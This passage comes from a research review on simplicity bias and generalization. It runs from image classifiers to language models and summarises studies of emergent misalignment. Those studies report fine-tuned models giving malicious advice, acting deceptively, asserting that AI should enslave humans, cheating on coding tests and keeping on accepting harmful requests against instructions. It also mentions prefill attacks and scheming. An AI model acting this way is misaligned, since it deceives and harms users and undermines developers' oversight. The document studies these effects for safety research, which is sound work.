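In medical imaging, a simple cue can limit a network's accuracy even when the cue carries real information. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained to find prostate tumours in either ordinary colour photographs of stained tissue or infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images had ten channels and recorded the tissue's chemistry in more detail. On patients not in the training data, the infrared networks were 76.4 percent accurate and the colour-photograph networks 83.9 percent.

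The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When a separate network converted them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the artificial images reached 83.2 percent. Compressing the ten channels to three didn't help, so the number of channels wasn't the problem either.

The infrared networks had learned to use almost only the average chemistry of each image. Averaging away all spatial detail and retraining lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for stained images. The infrared networks with and without spatial detail gave the same answer on 84 percent of the test images. Oh and colleagues argue that because average chemistry already classifies 82.6 percent of the training images correctly, little error remains to push a network towards learning shapes. Under the description-length theory, the shape model's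 advantage per image is too small to outweigh its added complexity with only 9,639 images. The researchers mention another infrared study in which spatial context did help. That study had a label for every pixel, so it had far more labels over which a small advantage could add up to outweigh the complexity.

Average chemistry is also informative about new patients, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. This may be why standard remedies did little, since most of them discourage a network from using its easiest cue, which here also removes useful evidence. The best remedy reached 80.4 percent, while a network given both the infrared image and its artificial stained version reached 84.7 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the data come from only 14 patients and the margins of error are about five points. Experts also drew the labels from the stained images, which may have favoured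 the networks trained on those images.

### Measured biases as forecasts of robustness

If simple cues cause failures, measuring a network's preference for certain cues might help predict its robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* on 48 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods and no extra data.

They measured three kinds of bias. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a bear with the surface of a clock. Low- and high-frequency biases measure how much accuracy a network keeps when an image has only its coarse or only its fine detail. Frequency here means frequency within the image, not the function frequency that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured. The critical band is the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition, and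 they described it by its width, centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise.

The next table gives the direction and strength of each correlation across all 48 networks, except where it says otherwise.

| Bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult photographs | Sketches, paintings and stylised images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More shape bias | Worse (strong) | No regular pattern | Better (moderate), without adversarial training | No regular pattern |
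| More low-frequency bias | None | None | None | Better |
| More high-frequency bias | Better (moderate to strong) | Better (moderate to strong) | Better (moderate to strong) | Worse |
| Narrower critical band | Better (strong) | Better (strong) | Weak | Worse (moderate) |
| Centre of critical band | None | None | None | None |

Peak sensitivity to noise correlated only slightly with test results, and most networks had nearly the same value. None of the biases correlated with better results on all four kinds of test. Even the high-frequency result is not clear-cut, because the gains level off or reverse once a network has a little of this bias. Some trends also changed direction when Gavrikov and Keuper looked separately at adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them.

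A network's shape bias alone is a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted or adversarial images. One network, trained on heavily altered images, had a shape bias of 0.52 and was 59.5 percent accurate on corrupted photographs and 40.4 percent accurate on adversarial images. An adversarially trained network had a similar shape bias, 0.54, but its accuracies were 37.5 and 65.3 percent. Another network, trained only on images with scrambled textures, had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the standard network, yet was slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs (39.8 against 41.1 percent).

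Plain accuracy on ImageNet predicted performance on most of the other tests reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.79 with their average. That average excludes stylised and adversarial images, for which ImageNet accuracy was not predictive. These are correlations among networks of one architecture, so Gavrikov and Keuper can rule out each of these biases as a sufficient predictor but cannot say what causes robustness. A single number would probably not predict performance under every shift, because relying on texture hurts a network badly only when the shift scrambles textures.

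### Tasks that need a weaker preference for simplicity

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks where a preference for simple functions is a disadvantage. The activation function strongly affects this preference, so they used an algorithm to design a new activation function for each task. The algorithm represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. In each round, it trained a fresh network with the current function, then adjusted the points to reduce the network's error on held-out data.

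The new activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for classifying small images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which researchers had already found by hand. The new activation functions helped more when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten options. On photographs of house numbers, they raised accuracy from 42.9 percent with ReLU to 54.1 percent. The images and classes were the same in both versions of the task, but when the network outputs a number, that output has to jump between distant values for images that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7. The more accurate networks did compute more complex functions.

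The new functions also helped on most of 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On addition modulo 27, a task known for grokking, networks with a learned activation function generalized about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and were no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed for the photographs made networks use them more, but with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. Designing that function required held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The method therefore requires knowing in advance which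 feature will remain reliable.

### A good bet on average and one given shift

A preference for simplicity is still a reasonable default. Networks work well on a wide range of real problems, and Teney and colleagues cite results from algorithmic information theory that favour simple rules when we average over many possible targets.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, also defend simplicity outside the training data. They trained an image generator on circles with four of the eight combinations of background, colour and size, and it drew the other four correctly. To study why, they trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output near four corners of a cube. These networks also copied correctly near the other four corners. When they deliberately trained networks to give wrong answers there, those networks needed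 larger weights. This supports the idea that the correct continuation was the simplest, but copying is about as simple as a target can be.

Their theorem concerns a learner that minimises its training error plus a penalty on complexity. Suppose several models fit the training distribution perfectly, and the true one is simpler than the others by a fixed margin. With a suitable penalty, the learner's additional error after the shift falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If the other models can be almost as simple as the true one, the theorem also requires them to be close to it, and the error falls more slowly.

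The theorem assumes that the true model is the simplest one that fits. In the waterbirds example, this assumption fails if every training photograph has the usual background, because the background model then fits perfectly and is simpler than the shape model. The same penalty leads the learner to choose the background model, and more photographs make that choice more certain. If some photographs are exceptions, the background model no longer fits the training distribution perfectly, so the assumption can hold, and if it does, enough data leads the learner to the shape model. Ge and colleagues also assume that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same after the shift, which excludes the case where volunteers stop swapping their labels.

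Suppose the simplest fit is the right rule in 90 out of 100 tasks. Without other information about a new task, we should expect the simplest fit to be right. But if we know that the background predicts the label in training, is easier to learn than the bird, and is about to change, then the task is one of the other ten. The average success rate is then irrelevant, and the networks' preference for simple rules is a reason to expect them to fail.

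## Whether the theory reaches the behaviour of language models

A person can list the features a network might use to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but it is much harder to list the rules a language model might learn from training to refuse requests for malware. It might learn to refuse all harmful requests, only requests that mention malware, or only requests typed into a chat window and not those it meets while working as an agent. All these rules could fit the training examples, but they would lead to different behaviour in the situations the developer most needs to predict. The same problem arises for honesty and for harmful habits such as cheating on coding tests.

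### Which prompts are close together

Measuring a function's frequency requires a distance between inputs. On a circle, that distance is the angle. For text there are several candidates, and they can give opposite results about which inputs are close. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ by one word, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. "Which command stops a running program?" shares almost no words with the first question but calls for the same answer. If we count changed words, refusal varies rapidly, and spectral bias implies that networks will learn it slowly. If we measure distance by meaning, refusal varies gradually and should be easy to learn.

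The choice also matters for distances inside a model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how much system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Two geometric measures of this change correlated at 0.99 with each other, but a measure based on cosine similarity correlated at 0.03 with one of them.

The neural tangent kernel has a better theoretical basis, because it describes how training on one input changes the output for another. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes a version for language models that uses gradients at the pretrained weights instead of random weights. If f(x) is the log-odds that the model refuses prompt x, a small training step on prompt x′ changes f(x) in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). When K(x, x′) is a tenth of K(x′, x′), a step that raises the log-odds of refusal by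 0.5 on the training prompt raises them by 0.05 on the new one.

This calculation is useful only if the kernel stays roughly constant during fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model). Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that the kernel theory often describes fine-tuning well on 14 language tasks when the task is posed as filling in a missing word. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) cites evidence that the late stage of fine-tuning follows the theory in many, but not all, modern architectures.

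### What each measure would have to predict

Even if we had a perfect kernel, we would still have to identify behaviours in it. Quintin Pope, in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, considers the kernel approach promising because the modes are possible behaviours and the eigenvalues show how easily a network learns each one. But while modes are easy to rank by frequency, they are hard to rank by how much they would incline a network towards liking geese, to use Pope's example. The same difficulty applies to values, deception and power-seeking.

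Pope suggests studying the kernels of pretrained language models, since pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn. Rough estimates of these kernels might be enough, because kernels can rank tasks by how hard they are for a network even when they predict its performance poorly. But Pope reviews evidence that the kernel keeps changing through most of training, and that a kernel computed at one point underestimates how fast real networks improve with more data.

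The other measures from earlier sections face different obstacles.

| Measure | What it compares | What it would have to predict about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modes | Whether the same parameter changes affect two prompts | How much training on one prompt changes refusal on another |
| Token sensitivity | How often changing one token changes the output | Which small edits turn a refusal into an answer |
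| Description length | How many bits each rule takes | Whether "refuse malware" or "refuse harm" is the cheaper fit |

Sensitivity is easy to measure, but it averages over many changes, and a developer needs to know about particular ones. Description length doesn't require a distance between prompts, but it does require a list of the competing rules and an estimate of how long a description each one needs. Marty and colleagues could estimate this length for recognising colour by shuffling everything else in the image. A prompt's harmfulness can't be isolated this way, because it depends on the rest of the prompt.

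### When the simpler solution is the dangerous one

A preference for simple solutions might still matter for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), even if nobody can measure it for a given behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, base this argument on singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian inference divides probability among weight settings. Suppose a complex solution has a slightly lower loss than a simple one. After n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

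(λ_complex − λ_simple) · ln n − (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex) · n,

where ℓ is the average loss and λ is a measure of complexity. Simple solutions have a low λ because many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

If the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 50 lower, the two terms are equal at about 54,500 examples. At 10,000 examples the log-odds are about 360 in favour of the simple solution, and at 100,000 they are about 424 in favour of the complex one. As with the waterbirds, the simpler solution is favoured until there is enough data.

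Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that the aligned solution is the more complex one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler than the aligned solution. Training might then select the heuristic even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. They add that some dangerous patterns, such as acquiring resources, may be easy to learn because they are useful for so many purposes.

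The formula shows that this could happen, but it doesn't show that aligned behaviour is the complex option. If honesty is simpler to describe than a policy of lying in selected situations, the same preference for simplicity favours honesty. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, which gradient descent may not follow. There is some evidence that the two behave similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a complex one with lower loss. In that experiment, however, the simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the training data.

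One objection is that trial and error has worked so far without such a theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that it also worked for early steam engines, until engineers raised the pressures and temperatures and fatal accidents made thermodynamics necessary. They accept another objection, that the theory may be too hard to develop.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

Sometimes even unlimited data would not determine which solution a model learns, because the competing solutions have the same loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability. They trained a transformer on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave it prompts such as abaa, which already break the rule about order. The model could still make the numbers equal by adding bb, and it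 completed 43.7 percent of such prompts in a similar way.

Minimizing the loss did not require this, since those prompts never occur in the data. The researchers also trained two other versions of the model, one with extra examples of good completions and one with extra examples of bad completions. Both reached the same test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates. The 43.7 percent must therefore come from inductive bias.

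Real prompts rarely have a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. Suppose one prompt in a million contains signs that nobody will check the answer. In the data, 90 percent of the answers to these prompts are honest, but a model answers honestly only 10 percent of the time. Its extra loss on these prompts is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Averaged over all prompts, that is 0.0000018, too little for any ordinary test to detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For a standard theoretical model of the data, they construct a distribution that is arbitrarily close to the true one but lacks this ability on long prompts.

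Models with nearly equal loss can also respond differently to further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

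The models' pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 models scored at least 30 percent, and only two of those were among the tenth of models with the lowest losses. Accuracy on new examples like those used in fine-tuning was no better a predictor. Its median was 89 percent, and many models that scored high on it failed the mixed test.

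The cause seems to be how each model represents the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation, the poor models' accuracy on the mixed test rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left it at 7 percent. Yang and Park found a similar benefit in Pythia, a family of real language models, but only when they copied representations from the deep layers. Anyone forecasting from behaviour before fine-tuning would therefore have missed the most important difference between these models.

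### Sudden changes during pretraining

A model's way of generalizing can also change during a single training run. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports that most internal features begin to form around one point in training and that more complex ones appear later, much as the theory that networks learn simple patterns first would suggest. But Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that some abilities appear, vanish and return.

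In one test, a prompt contains subtraction and addition problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last problem breaks the pattern, so the model has to calculate the answer instead of continuing the count. OLMo3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

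Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, though their modes are ways of solving a task, not eigenfunctions of a kernel. A single training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small test of this idea, continued training on data selected to favour one solution kept the model on that solution. Fixed-kernel theory has no obvious explanation for mode-hopping, because under that theory the error in each eigenfunction shrinks steadily.

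The swings also affect fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. Even a correct theory of the architecture and the fine-tuning data would not predict the direction of the change without information about the checkpoint.

Their simple tests did help choose between checkpoints. A checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests scored 36.3 percent on difficult science questions after training on mathematics, while one from 4.9 trillion tokens that did badly scored 29.8 percent. After general post-training, the two also differed in how well they resisted attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model (53 against 21 percent).

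### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. Surprisingly, some of the resulting models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans when given prompts unrelated to code. Other researchers later got similar effects by training models on bad medical or financial advice.

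Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people in a small survey did not expect the effect and that he knows of no theory that predicted it. Comparisons between datasets show that the meaning of the examples matters. Training on similar code without security flaws did not cause broad misalignment, and the effect mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

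Evans's tentative explanation is that training changes the personality of the assistant that the model simulates. An assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a strange character, rare in the pretraining text. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so simulating one may be an easier way to fit the new data. This is an argument about description length, measured relative to the pretrained model. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to measure the description length of each personality before fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues still call for a science that can predict when and why such effects occur.

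### Training loss and broad misalignment

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for predictors of emergent misalignment in the training run, the original model and the data. They fine-tuned three models, two from the Qwen family and Phi-4, on insecure code and several kinds of advice. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Other language models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

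Models that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly were usually more misaligned in other ways too. In most cases, each halving of the training loss came with a roughly equal drop in the harmlessness score. Even training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though training on the most downvoted answers caused more.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effect under a different learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules (29, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*), including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. For every pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than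 the other, they recorded the difference in alignment score.

This search did not find a schedule that fitted the bad advice equally well while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour clearly safer. The largest difference was 16 to 17 points with 24 test questions but only about 2 points with 320, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find such a schedule.

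### Predicting the score of each question

Some questions drew much more harmful answers than others, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which. They recorded the model's activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning, projected them onto 150 random directions, and squared the results. A linear regression on these squares then predicted the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning.

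On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 39 to 52 percent of the variation in scores for models trained on financial advice, and 22 to 38 percent for those trained on insecure code. Compared with always guessing the average, it reduced the typical error from 24.1 points to 16.4 in the best case and from 24.0 to 20.8 in the worst. The signal is real, since none of 200 random reshufflings of the scores produced a comparable fit, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

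This is a statistical forecast that Zhang and colleagues did not derive from spectral theory. It uses random directions rather than kernel modes, and its regression does not use eigenvalues. The regression is also fitted to scores on other questions, measured after fine-tuning. The method can therefore predict how a fine-tuned model will answer new questions once the model has been tested on similar ones, but not how an untried dataset will change a model.

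Another of their results is closer to kernel theory. They measured how much of a test question's activation lay in the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. During fine-tuning, questions with more overlap changed more like the training prompts did. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in how similar the changes were, against 3 percent for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 percent.

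### Distance from the fine-tuning data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a single distance instead of a regression. They averaged the original model's activations over the fine-tuning prompts and measured each test prompt's cosine distance from this average (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two). They tested 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

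The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern. But the researchers reported results from the layer that gave the best correlation, and averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts, which removes much of the noise. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

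A simple kernel calculation predicts a pattern like this. If fine-tuning changed only a model's output weights, the kernel value for two prompts would be the dot product of their last-layer activations. If every training example also pushed the output equally hard, the total effect on a new prompt would be proportional to the dot product of its activation with the average training activation. Real fine-tuning changes many layers, and Li and colleagues do not derive their distance this way. Still, the resemblance is a reason to test whether full kernels predict the effect better.

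The distance did not reliably predict how the harmfulness score changed when a prompt was paraphrased or had a random token or two added to the end. The added tokens hardly change a prompt's meaning, yet the highest and lowest scores they produced differed by an average of 52 to 74 points. A forecast that treats prompts with the same meaning as equivalent can therefore be badly wrong. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted the changes better than distance did, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

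On average, fine-tuning data written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. Li and colleagues also argue against explaining the effect by a general evil persona, because instructing a model to be evil does not produce the same relation between harmfulness and distance. This shows that fine-tuning is not simply equivalent to such an instruction, but it could still change some part of the model that many personas share.

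### When a habit spreads beyond its training context

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose such a shared part in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and call it the default persona. In one experiment, they took a small Qwen model that had always refused harmful requests and fine-tuned it to accept them, after which it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance only to 26.2 percent, so the new behaviour partly persisted despite the instruction.

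To study when habits spread, the researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours, each under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' mistakes, and cheating on coding tests. They defined narrowness as how much more often a behaviour occurred under its training prompt than under the others. A model that mentioned goblins 90 percent of the time under its training prompt and 20 percent elsewhere would have a narrowness of 70 points.

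Habits stayed narrower when the model's activations with the training prompt were farther from its activations with no system prompt, which represent the default persona. This correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance before fine-tuning, so it can be used to rank system prompts in advance by how far a habit is likely to spread, but not to predict how often the habit will appear.

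They also deliberately cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model on unrelated web text to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would without one. When they taught this model to cheat on coding tests under the playful prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating appeared about as often under other prompts. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The distance therefore seems to have some causal effect on narrowness, but the size of that effect depends heavily on the behaviour.

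### An empirical science of generalization

These forecasts come from observing fine-tuned models, not from a theory of how networks learn. Some alignment researchers want to build a science from such observations. They would train a model on narrow data and test it for a broader trait, then try changes such as filtering the pretraining data to see which of several rules with similar loss the model learns.

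In a discussion of this plan, one reader asked whether research on inductive bias bears on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, since inductive bias seemed to belong to a much lower level of abstraction. The plan's author agreed, and avoids the term for that reason, but expects any science of high-level tendencies to be consistent with theories of simpler cases. This gives spectral bias a modest role, which could grow if kernels turn out to predict how habits spread between prompts.

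An empirical science also needs reliable measurements of the behaviour it predicts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for 8 kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviours. A correct forecast of the overall rate could therefore fail to show whether a model will deceive its users or give them dangerous advice.

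Unnoticed properties of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.
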